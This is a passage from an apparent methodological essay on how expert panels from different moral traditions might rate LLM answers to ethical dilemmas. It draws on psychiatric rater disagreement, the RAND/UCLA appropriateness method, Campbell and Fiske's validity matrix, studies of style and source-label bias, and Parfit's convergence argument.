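The psychiatrists disagreed more about some conditions than others. On a five-point scale, their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but hallucinations rank slightly higher in the paper's table. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), though it is only about 0.14 points.

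### Is the disagreement principled?

After the rating, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three orientations. Rater A put safety first and considered whether each answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help afterward, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, because an answer that suits one community might be wrong for another.

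The interviews are evidence that principles played a part in the disagreement. Rater C gave a high boundaries score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater C reasoned that an AI doesn't know how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. A thoughtful clinician could hold either view, and the difference between the views predicts the steady gap between the raters' average scores, which carelessness would not produce.

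The scale's wording could also have caused the disagreement. A score of 2 on boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", so an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), as we might expect from someone who read "no disclaimer" literally. Rater A may have given more weight to the part of the scale about recommending professional care.

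The training session makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it allowed only about 11 minutes per factor. A better check would be to have raters score separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care when needed. If Raters A and C gave matching scores on both, they would agree about what the answers contained, and any remaining disagreement would be one of principle, over whether an AI ought to include the reminder.

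Some of the statistical evidence is also weaker than it seems. The team points out that when Rater A gave an answer a 4 on boundaries, Rater C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so the figure would be close to 92% even if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

Jafari and colleagues also take the negative alpha on boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But the single-rater reliability for the same factor is positive, which means that, on average, an answer one psychiatrist scored above their own usual level got slightly above-average scores from the others too. Alpha can still be negative when the answers differ little, because it counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement. For example, scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5 from one rater and 2, 2, 2 and 3 from another give an alpha of −0.47.

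The paper also argues that Rater C's scores are coherent because Rater C found the answers both less helpful and more harmful than the other raters did. But a 5 on the study's severity scale means "No foreseeable harm", so Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that, of the three raters, Rater C found the answers least harmful, unless Rater C used the scale backwards. Finding the answers safe but impersonal would also be coherent, but the paper doesn't describe that view.

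The most serious limitation is that each orientation had only one representative. Rater C was the only psychiatrist with the cultural orientation, so nobody can separate the effect of that orientation from Rater C's own habits. The three raters also differed in speciality and had between four and 13 years of experience. Raters A and B both called their theoretical orientation biopsychosocial, meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together, yet Rater A gave higher scores than Rater B on every factor.

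The paper defines a clinician's "framework" broadly enough to include the effects of "idiosyncratic professional, lived, and cultural experiences". The psychiatrists did have different frameworks by that definition, but a framework that belongs to one person is not a frame that several panellists could share.

Recruiting three psychiatrists with each orientation before the rating began would have helped the team tell whether Rater C's low scores on boundaries came from the cultural orientation. If all three culturally oriented psychiatrists had averaged about 2 while the other six averaged between 3.5 and 4, the orientation would be a likely cause. If the two besides Rater C had averaged 3.7, like the others, the low scores would probably be particular to Rater C. Even two per orientation would have shown whether a second culturally oriented psychiatrist agreed with the first.

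Jafari and colleagues say that larger pools of raters cannot resolve the disagreement. Even if that is right, more raters could show where it comes from. They also call for replication with other expert panels and recommend that experts declare their frameworks before rating. A moral panel should do both. If its experts declare their frameworks only after the ratings are in, almost any pattern of scores can seem to follow from some moral philosophy.

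### The RAND/UCLA method

Medical researchers have studied expert disagreement for much longer. In the 1980s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to judge when a procedure is worth doing. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the method combines the available evidence with expert judgement. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

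1. Researchers review the literature and write a list of patient scenarios, usually hundreds or thousands of them.
2. A panel, traditionally of nine doctors, rates each scenario at home. A 1 means that the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse.
3. The panellists meet for a day or two. Each sees her own ratings and the spread of everyone's, and a moderator leads a discussion of the disagreements.
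4. The panellists rate every scenario again, individually.

A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for that kind of patient, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain" and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". If the panel disagrees, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, disagreement usually means that at least three members rated the scenario from 1 to 3 and at least three rated it from 7 to 9.

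The method's second round is meant to separate "real" disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from tiredness or misunderstanding. Panelists do not have to reach a consensus. The psychiatrists had no second round. If they had met again after rating, Raters A and C could have found out whether they were reading the boundaries scale differently.

Jafari and colleagues worry that longer discussion makes experts conform, while Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control this. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) reports that ratings usually move closer together in the second round, which fits both views.

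The method's definition of disagreement ignores who gave each rating, so a moral panel shouldn't copy it. Suppose a nine-member panel includes two Confucians. If both give an answer a 1 and the other seven panellists give it a 9, the median is 9 and only two ratings are low. The method would classify the answer as appropriate, without disagreement, even though every Confucian on the panel gave it the lowest score.

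*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* also describes a newer rule, which uses the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if

distance > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − *m*|,

where *m* is the point halfway between the two percentiles. The manual's example is a panel of twelve in which six people rate a scenario from 1 to 3, four give it a 6, and two give it a 7 or 8. The older rule finds no disagreement, since a panel of twelve needs four ratings at each end. Under the newer rule, the percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the distance is 3.7, just above the threshold of 3.63. This detects a split that the older rule misses, but it would still miss the two Confucians, because their ratings are too few to affect either percentile.

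Researchers have used the method on an ethical subject. For *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, 14 panellists rated advice on how to obtain informed consent in clinical studies. They were five patient representatives, three investigators, two people from the pharmaceutical industry, a regulator and three ethics experts. On a panel of that size, disagreement requires at least five ratings at each end of the scale. If all three ethics experts had given a recommendation a 1 and everyone else had given it a 9, the panel would therefore have approved it "with agreement".

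The manual's advice on recruitment doesn't transfer well to moral panels either. Fitch and colleagues suggest avoiding people with rigid views on the subject, which makes sense if the aim is to pool clinical judgement. Here, it could exclude the committed Kantians and Catholics whose judgements the organisers want to compare.

### Changing who sits on the panel

In these panels, the closest equivalent to different moral traditions is different medical specialties. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, re-examined a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the panel's vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery at 5.6 on average, while the other members averaged 4.3. The vascular surgeons' ratings were close to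 their professional society's recommendations. A panel of only vascular surgeons would probably have approved the operation for more patients.

Researchers found a similar pattern with back pain. In *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995) compared how a mixed panel of medical doctors and chiropractors and a panel of only chiropractors rated spinal manipulation, which chiropractors perform. The 2016 overview of expert panels reports that people who use the treatment were more likely to consider it appropriate, and for more conditions, than people who do not.

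These studies show that ratings can differ systematically between groups of experts, but they don't show why. Vascular surgeons may rate the operation higher because they know more about what it can achieve, because they remember the patients it saved, or because they earn their living from it. A moral panel would face a similar problem if Catholic theologians, many of whom work for Catholic institutions, rated an answer about Church schools higher than the other panelists did.

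The large number of scenarios can also make such findings look more certain than they are. The difference on the aneurysm panel had a *p*-value below 0.001, but all the ratings came from nine people. If the analysis treated every rating as independent, that *p*-value is weak evidence about other surgeons.

### Repeating a panel with new members

Repeating a panel with new members is a more direct way to find out how much its result depends on who is on it. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) did this for two procedures in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. For each procedure, they formed three panels of nine by drawing at random, within set categories, from experts nominated by the specialist societies. The three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

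| Procedure and judgement | Agreement among panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring blood flow to the heart: inappropriate or not | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Restoring blood flow to the heart: necessary or not | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not | 70–88% | 0.51 |

In the first row, kappa is much lower than the raw agreement, probably because the panels rarely called heart procedures inappropriate.

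Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had already had the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, which presumably means the share was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classified as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers conclude that such criteria may help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves decide an individual patient's care.

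Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) are more favourable in the title of their review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, but their judgement concerns assessing overuse and underuse, not choosing treatment for one patient. A moral panel should be similarly cautious about single answers. If errors on individual answers partly cancel out over a few hundred answers, the panel could compare two LLMs more reliably than it could judge whether one reply to the daughter was unacceptable.

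Fitch and colleagues link the lower agreement on hysterectomy to weaker scientific evidence, which would be a warning for moral panels. However, agreement corrected for chance was almost the same for both procedures (kappas of 0.52 and 0.51), which complicates that explanation.

Separate panels considering the same questions have agreed less when the subject was vaguer. In *Conducting Online Expert panels*, four panels recruited in the same way considered 11 possible features of "continuous quality improvement", an approach to improving health care. Kappa across the panels was 0.36, and all four gave the same verdict on only five features. Agreement was higher between the two larger panels (0.38) than between the two smaller ones (0.24), but one pair of each size is too few to show that size was the reason. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases*, a plan for a later study,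 describes the reproducibility of online and in-person panels as rarely better than moderate.

### No direct test with moral traditions

None of these studies had several experts from each of several named moral traditions rate the same AI answers and then measured agreement both within and between the traditions. Neither did the benchmarks in earlier sections. Someone may have run such a study, but these are the closest designs:

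| Study | Frames | Experts in each frame | What was rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three clinical orientations, identified after the rating | One | AI answers |
| *MoReBench*'s check on human grading | None | Two experts in total | AI answers |
| The AllFaith study of religious omission | Religious traditions, which supplied questions | None, because an LLM did the rating | AI answers |
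| Herrin and colleagues | Vascular surgeons and other panel members | More than one | Surgical scenarios |

We can't infer from the medical results how far Kantian and Confucian panellists would diverge, but two differences suggest that a moral panel would agree less across frames than a medical panel does across specialities. First, doctors on a RAND panel all weigh the same things, because the method requires them to compare a procedure's health benefits with its harms and ignore its cost. A utilitarian and a Confucian may disagree about which considerations count. Second, doctors can settle some disputes by looking up a trial, but no trial could establish what the daughter owes her father. Agreement within a frame is harder to predict, because scholars of the same texts may have spent their careers disagreeing about them.

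Organisers can adopt medicine's practice of repeating a panel. They could recruit a second group of Kantians, utilitarians and Confucians in the same way as the first and ask them to rate perhaps fifty of the same answers. If the Confucians in both groups score an answer much lower than the other panellists do, the gap is unlikely to come from the habits of the particular Confucians on the first panel.

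## When traditions agree in their ratings, what has been measured?

Repeating a panel with new members can show whether its ratings stay much the same, but not what they measure. If Kantians, Confucians and utilitarians all score one reply above another, they may have recognised better reasoning, but they may also have preferred the longer reply or the one whose conclusion they liked.

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as the result of both a trait (what the tester wants to measure) and a method (how she measures it). With one trait and one method, nobody can tell how much each contributes. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske tabulate the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

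One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren from 1934. The children's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Anyone who saw only the 0.74 might conclude that polite children are honest. The children may instead have been recording whom they liked, which psychologists call a halo effect. (The word-association test was itself unreliable, which explains some of the gap.)

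### Frames as methods

On a moral panel, the frames can serve as the methods, while reasoning quality, frame fidelity and verdict acceptability are the traits. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions, which become:

1. Different frames' scores for the same trait correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations are higher than the correlations between different traits scored by different frames. For example, Kantians' quality scores follow Confucians' quality scores more closely than they follow Confucians' verdict scores.
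3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits scored by the same frame. Kantians' quality scores follow Confucians' quality scores more closely than they follow the Kantians' own verdict scores.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever frames supply the scores.

Condition 1 tests convergent validity, and the others test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed condition 2, and they thought that failing condition 3 was probably typical of research on individual differences.

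Only reasoning quality fits this scheme neatly. When a question is contested, ratings of verdict acceptability should differ across frames, so a low correlation between those ratings isn't a fault in the measurement. Campbell and Fiske allow for this, since they hold that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know.

Frame fidelity is also awkward, because Kantians and Confucians judge different passages. The organisers could check a Confucian's fidelity scores by asking a second Confucian to count the errors in the same passages against standard texts. Both traits still belong in the matrix, because quality scores should differ from the scores on each of them.

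### Are panellists scoring conclusions they like?

Suppose a panel rates answers to two sets of questions. The frames mostly disagree about the verdicts in the contested set and mostly agree about them in the uncontested set:

| Correlation between | Contested questions | Uncontested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scores from different frames | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quality and verdict scores from the same frame | 0.75 | 0.75 |
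| Quality scores from one frame and verdict scores from another | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Verdict scores from different frames | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both sets show real agreement on quality, at 0.60, but they fail condition 3 because 0.60 is lower than 0.75. A Kantian's quality scores are closer to her own verdict scores than to a Confucian's quality scores, so she may be rewarding conclusions she likes.

The bottom row helps to show how much this matters. If liking the conclusion were the only thing that two frames' quality scores had in common, those scores would correlate at

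0.75 × 0.75 × (correlation between the frames' verdict scores).

For the uncontested questions, this comes to 0.45, or three quarters of the observed agreement. For the contested questions it is 0.11, so most of the 0.60 must have another source. This is consistent with the results for Condition 2, which the contested set passes (0.60 against 0.35) and the uncontested set fails (0.60 against 0.60).

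Both estimates are probably a little low, because random errors in the verdict scores weaken their measured link with quality. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's approach with latent correlations, which are meant to remove such errors.

Panelists' agreement about an answer's quality is more informative when their traditions disagree about the verdict. An evaluator might get a higher agreement figure by choosing questions on which the traditions already agree, but she then couldn't tell whether the panelists were rewarding good reasoning or a conclusion they shared.

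The 0.75 could also arise if panellists are judging the arguments on their merits. They may accept a conclusion because the argument persuaded them, or the strongest arguments in the set may happen to support popular conclusions. The organisers can rule out the second possibility by including equal numbers of strong and weak arguments for each verdict. If weak arguments for a verdict the panellists like still outscore strong arguments for one they dislike, the panellists are scoring conclusions.

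### What a shared cue does to the evidence

A shared cue is something other than quality that moves every frame's ratings in the same direction, such as a conclusion the raters like. Suppose that under each of three frames, a well-reasoned answer has a 0.8 probability of approval and a poorly reasoned one has a 0.4 probability. Approval under one frame doubles the odds that the answer is well reasoned, because 0.8/0.4 = 2.

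If the frames make their errors independently, all three approve a good answer with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a poor one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Unanimous approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 8. If all three follow the same cue, they approve or reject together, and unanimous approval only doubles the odds, as a single frame's approval would.

Most panels will fall somewhere between these extremes. The next table assumes that the frames follow a common cue on some answers and judge independently on the rest, and that half of all answers are good:

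| Answers on which all frames follow one cue | Unanimous approval multiplies the odds by | Chance that an approved answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 89% |
| One in five | 4.3 | 81% |
| Half | 2.8 | 74% |
| All | 2.0 | 67% |

If the frames follow the same cue on only one answer in five, the multiplier falls by almost half. Adding frames doesn't help if they follow it too. Unanimous agreement among ten independent frames would multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten followed one cue, it would still only double them.

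Higher agreement can be a bad sign. In this example, the approvals of two independent frames would correlate at only 0.17, because each frame makes many errors of its own. If both followed the same cue, their approvals would correlate at 1. The organisers therefore can't judge independence from the agreement figure and have to look for shared cues directly.

### Style and length

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the others were the best answers from a class of 68 undergraduates. The participants didn't know that an AI was involved, and only seven guessed this when asked who had written the passages.

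Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the student's, and agreed with them more. They had no significant preference on compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4's overall lead was consistent but modest. Averaged over all ten qualities, the typical participant preferred GPT-4's passage in 1.4 more pairs than she preferred the student's.

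Scores on the ten qualities tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.82), and Aharoni and colleagues averaged them for this reason. The pattern could also reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked a passage rated its writer as more intelligent, fairer and a better person. But a halo effect can't fully explain the ratings, because participants favoured GPT-4 by about three pairs on intelligence and by none on compassion.

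GPT-4's passages were also about 25% longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. The team limited GPT-4 to 600 characters but chose not to match the lengths because it wanted GPT-4's ordinary output. The title of a 2025 reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. The original experiment can't rule this out, and Aharoni and colleagues accept that readers may infer a message's quality from its wording.

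Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

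As the word "perceived" in its title indicates, the study measured how expert the advice seemed to members of the public, who may not notice when a fluent paragraph skips a step in its reasoning. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Meincke and colleagues reduced both problems in a pilot study. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Participants who didn't know the sources still chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Since the preference persisted when the styles were closer, tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation in every study. But two writers with similar tones can still differ in how smoothly they argue, and the team says its participants judged substance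 and delivery together.

In the pilot, eleven experts (academics and clergy) also chose between the two pieces of advice, and they preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. With so few people, the result is compatible with a clear preference for either source. The paper also doesn't compare the clergy's traditions.

A panel can test for style with four versions of the same answer:

| | Polished prose | Plain prose |
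|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| One invalid step | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The invalid step should sound reasonable. An example is "If the daughter owed her father nothing, she could keep her job. She can keep her job, so she owes him nothing." This doesn't follow, because she might owe him something she can provide while working. If panellists score version 3 above version 2 for logic, they are rewarding polish, and if this happens in every frame, the agreement is evidence of a shared taste in prose.

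No panellist should see two versions of the same answer. Within each frame, the organisers can give one version to some panellists and another to the rest, rotating the versions from answer to answer.

The organisers could also have one editor rewrite all the outputs in a single style, and ask an expert from each frame to confirm that no reasons were lost. If the correlation between frames fell from 0.60 to 0.30 after the rewrite, style had probably produced much of the original agreement.

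Length is easier to check because the organisers can add it to the matrix as another trait. If quality correlates with word count at 0.50 in every frame, length could account for 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the 0.60. That is an upper estimate of the bias, since longer answers may deserve some of their higher ratings for including more considerations.

### Beliefs about who wrote the answer

Meincke and colleagues' main experiment isolated the effect of source labels by showing participants the same pairs of advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, either with or without labels. Participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% of the time with them. This drop of about seven percentage points made Appiah's advice the more frequent choice.

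Labels influence AI judges too. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and several LLMs which of two texts better captured a literary style. They sometimes told the judges that a human had written the AI's text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that the label biased both people and LLMs, and that it biased the LLMs more. The experiment tested literary taste, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ethics. But organisers who use an LLM to screen answers should hide the source from it as well.

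Panellists can still guess who wrote an answer when its source is hidden. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied such guesses in *A moral Turing test*. They collected short justifications for moral and everyday choices from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. A separate group of 230 adults, mostly in the UK, guessed who had written each justification and said whether they agreed with it.

Participants agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people, they agreed more with the justifications that were written by AI. Many apparently thought a human had written the AI arguments they liked.

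That pattern also leaves cause and effect uncertain. Nobody randomly assigned participants' beliefs about authorship, so some may have disagreed with an argument first and then decided that a machine must have written it. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the label itself changes ratings. The models Garcia and colleagues used are also several generations old.

The team also tried disguising the AI's answers. It had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's justifications and add typing errors, which made them harder to detect. Participants then showed no preference for AI or human justifications in the difficult dilemmas. This is weak evidence that the AI's advantage had been stylistic, because the preference for AI had been statistically significant only for the newer model, whose answers the team did not rewrite. The instructions also limited each rewritten answer to 120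 characters, which could easily remove a reason along with the style.

Garcia and colleagues state in their abstract that length and typing errors influenced both detection and agreement. In their results section, which is the better guide, they report no detectable effect on agreement.

They also found that words such as "lives" and "save" made participants more likely to think that an AI had written a justification, even though the models were no more utilitarian than the human writers. A Kantian panellist might therefore mark down a utilitarian argument partly because it sounds like a chatbot. That belief about the source would make the frames seem to diverge more than they do.

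To test for this, the organisers can tell a random half of each frame's panellists that a moral philosopher wrote a particular answer, and tell the other half that an AI wrote it. They should explain the deception afterwards. If deception is unacceptable, they can instead ask all panellists to guess the source after the last rating and check whether scores follow the guesses, although this has the same problem of cause and effect.

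### Answers too vague to offend anyone

An answer can win approval from every tradition by saying very little. "You should weigh your responsibilities carefully and choose what feels right for your family" gives neither a Kantian nor a Confucian much to reject. But there is little evidence that raters favor vague answers. Garcia and colleagues removed answers such as "it depends" before the rating began, so their results can't show whether raters would have favored them.

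Meincke and colleagues found some evidence against it. For four of their 20 dilemmas, participants who had read the advice chose the AI less often than participants who had only been asked whose advice they would want. In those dilemmas, one of which was whether to move unattended beach gear, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. These dilemmas were also less emotional than the others, and the team noticed the pattern only afterwards.

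Those participants judged how useful the advice was. A panellist judging whether an answer is acceptable within her tradition may rate a vague answer more favourably, because it contains nothing specific to reject.

A simple check is to ask each panellist to write down what the answer tells the daughter to do. If the Kantian writes "keep her job" and the Confucian writes "go home", they may both have approved the answer while reading different advice in it. The organisers can also ask the panel to rate a version that gives the same reasons but commits to a verdict. If the vague version scores higher for reasoning quality in every frame, the panel is rewarding caution. It would be normal for the committed version to score lower on verdict acceptability alone.

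### Common training

A Kantian and a utilitarian from similar philosophy departments may have learned to reward the same habits, such as defining terms and answering an objection before the conclusion. Campbell and Fiske advise testers to vary their methods as much as possible when they can't make them fully independent, for instance by using observers with different roles.

Raters can agree because their judgments aren't independent. In an assessment study of psychologists, ratings by staff and teammates tended to agree better with each other than with the psychologists' ratings of themselves. Staff and teammates both saw the person from outside, and the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when they made their own. On a moral panel, independent first-round ratings would prevent members from seeing each other's ratings first, but a Kantian and a utilitarian might still agree because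 they had similar educations.

None of the studies above measured how much shared training raises agreement between moral traditions. A panel could measure this by recruiting both academics and non-academics from each tradition where possible, such as a Catholic moral theologian and a Catholic hospital chaplain. If the academics agree more with academics from other traditions than with non-academics from their own, their training is probably affecting the ratings.

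The organisers could also test whether the form of an answer affects its ratings by presenting the same reasons once as a numbered argument and once as a story about a daughter whom others admire. If academics from every frame preferred the numbered version, that would suggest they are rewarding a familiar format.

### The same score for different reasons

Even without any of these cues, raters can agree on a score for different reasons, as with the three experts who might all give the reply to the daughter 3 out of 7. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* provides evidence of this from simpler judgements. Three people from a pool of five labelled each of 500 short moral cases, and several LLMs labelled the same cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority in 88–89% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.85.

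To compare the moral grounds that annotators and LLMs recorded, the researchers divided the number of grounds that two annotators shared by the number that either had chosen. If one chose harm and justice and the other chose harm and gratitude, the overlap would be 1/3. The averages were:

| Type of case | Two people | A person and an LLM | Two frontier LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday actions | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
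| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

(The middle column also includes four smaller open models.)

People often gave different grounds from LLMs, but they also often differed from each other. The overlap in grounds was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower between a person and an LLM than between two people, so these figures alone are weak evidence that LLMs reason from different values.

The pattern of choices is better evidence. When someone asked to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car," all the people and LLMs rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every LLM marked it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The difference is systematic, but the human choices come from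 only five annotators with broadly similar Central European backgrounds.

Campbell and Fiske warn that a supposed trait may not be a single thing. If panelists using different frames consistently reward different passages, "reasoning quality" may refer to several qualities that happened to occur together in this set of answers.

To find out whether panellists from different frames agreed for different reasons, the organisers can check whether their written explanations cite the same passages less often between frames than within them. They can also delete the passage about the father from some copies. If only the Confucians' scores fall, the original agreement depended on the answer giving each frame something different to like. Deleting passages is a stronger test than asking for reasons, because a panellist who was won over by the prose may sincerely cite the argument.

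## Does agreement between moral traditions show that an answer is right?

Suppose an LLM tells the daughter that she may keep her job and pay for carers, as long as she visits her father most days. Kantian, utilitarian and Confucian panellists all accept the verdict, and the organisers have checked that length, style and beliefs about authorship didn't sway them. The organisers might conclude that:

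- the answer is probably right;
- people can justify it publicly, because members of each tradition have reasons of their own to accept it; or
- it is safe to act on, because someone who follows it is unlikely to do anything seriously wrong.

An answer can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. In the 1980s, the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a British committee that advised on research using human embryos. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, while others thought its status was much lower and stressed the medical benefits. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) recounts that most members recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

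A government could publicly defend the 14-day limit on embryo research as a compromise. But the agreement was no evidence that an embryo's moral status changes on day 14, and anyone who gave embryos the same moral status as adults would not have thought the research morally safe.

### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) makes the most ambitious argument that moral theories converge. Parfit denies that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists disagree deeply, writing that they "are climbing the mountain on different sides" (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*' review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*).

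He calls the shared view the Triple Theory. In the version in Parfit (2006), *Climbing the mountain*, an early draft of the book, an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that is optimific (things would go best if everyone accepted it), that is the only one everyone could rationally will to be universal, and that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Kant asks whether a person could rationally will that everyone act on her maxim, the policy behind her act. Parfit thinks this gives wrong results, partly because so much depends on how narrowly she frames the policy. He asks instead which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
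2. Everyone could rationally will the optimific principles. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go as well as possible, and nobody's personal reasons are strong enough to make this choice irrational.
3. No other principles pass, because under any significantly worse set somebody would bear a cost that she could not rationally will.
4. The revised Kantian test therefore selects the same principles as rule consequentialism. Parfit argues that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so Scanlon's contractualism selects them too.

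The argument depends heavily on step 2. The optimific principles might require someone to give up her life for several strangers. Parfit thinks she could rationally accept or refuse this. A critic who thinks she has decisive reason to refuse will reject step 2.

Other critics object to the versions of the theories that Parfit uses. Morgan (2009) argues that he significantly misrepresents Kant. Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, thinks the argument is unsound, partly because of how Parfit treats rule consequentialism. A rule's effects can depend on how many people accept it. Pacifism, for instance, might be best if everyone accepted it but disastrous if a tenth of people did not. Ridge argues that a plausible rule consequentialism would handle different levels of acceptance differently from Parfit's version.

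Even if Parfit's argument works, it covers less than his image of one mountain suggests. In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, McNaughton and Rawling describe his claim as being about three theories "suitably interpreted". Parfit revises Kant's test and includes rule consequentialism but not act consequentialism. All three theories are secular, so the argument gives no reason to expect Confucians or Catholics to reach the same conclusions.

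The Triple Theory also doesn't settle the daughter's case. Two people who accept it could still disagree about whether things would go better if adult children generally relied on paid carers.

### Many routes to one result

Philosophers of science have a more general argument for trusting convergence. They call a result robust when several different methods lead to it. For example, Jean Perrin helped convince physicists that atoms exist by estimating the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance from unrelated phenomena, including the jiggling of tiny particles in water and the blue of the sky. The estimates matched, which would be a strange coincidence if atoms didn't exist.

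Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argues that scientists have long used several methods to "triangulate" on one result in this way. He opens with Charles Peirce's advice that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. He also quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who described truth as "the intersection of independent lies". Something similar could hold in ethics. Kantian ethics and utilitarianism cannot both be entirely true, but if two such different theories permit the same act, perhaps the verdict doesn't depend on whatever is false in either.

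The methods need to be at least partly independent. Wimsatt, quoted by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people presume independence on too little evidence. Different starting points aren't enough, according to Stegenga and Menon. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, they show that pieces of evidence that depend on different theories or assumptions can support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone.

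Imagine these probabilities for the daughter's case:

| | If she really may keep her job | If she really may not |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics permits it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Confucian ethics permits it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both permit it | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Taken alone, either tradition's verdict that she may keep her job multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by 1.5 (0.60/0.40). When both traditions give that verdict, the odds are multiplied by 0.86 (0.30/0.35), so their agreement is slight evidence against it. This could happen if the traditions tended to be right in different cases but shared a prejudice that led them to make the same mistakes.

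Perrin's methods may also be a poor comparison for moral theories, because each of his estimates started from a measurement. A closer comparison might be several simplified models of an economy that all predict the same thing. Harris explains in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still dispute whether agreement among models confirms their conclusion at all.

### Agreement that philosophers built in

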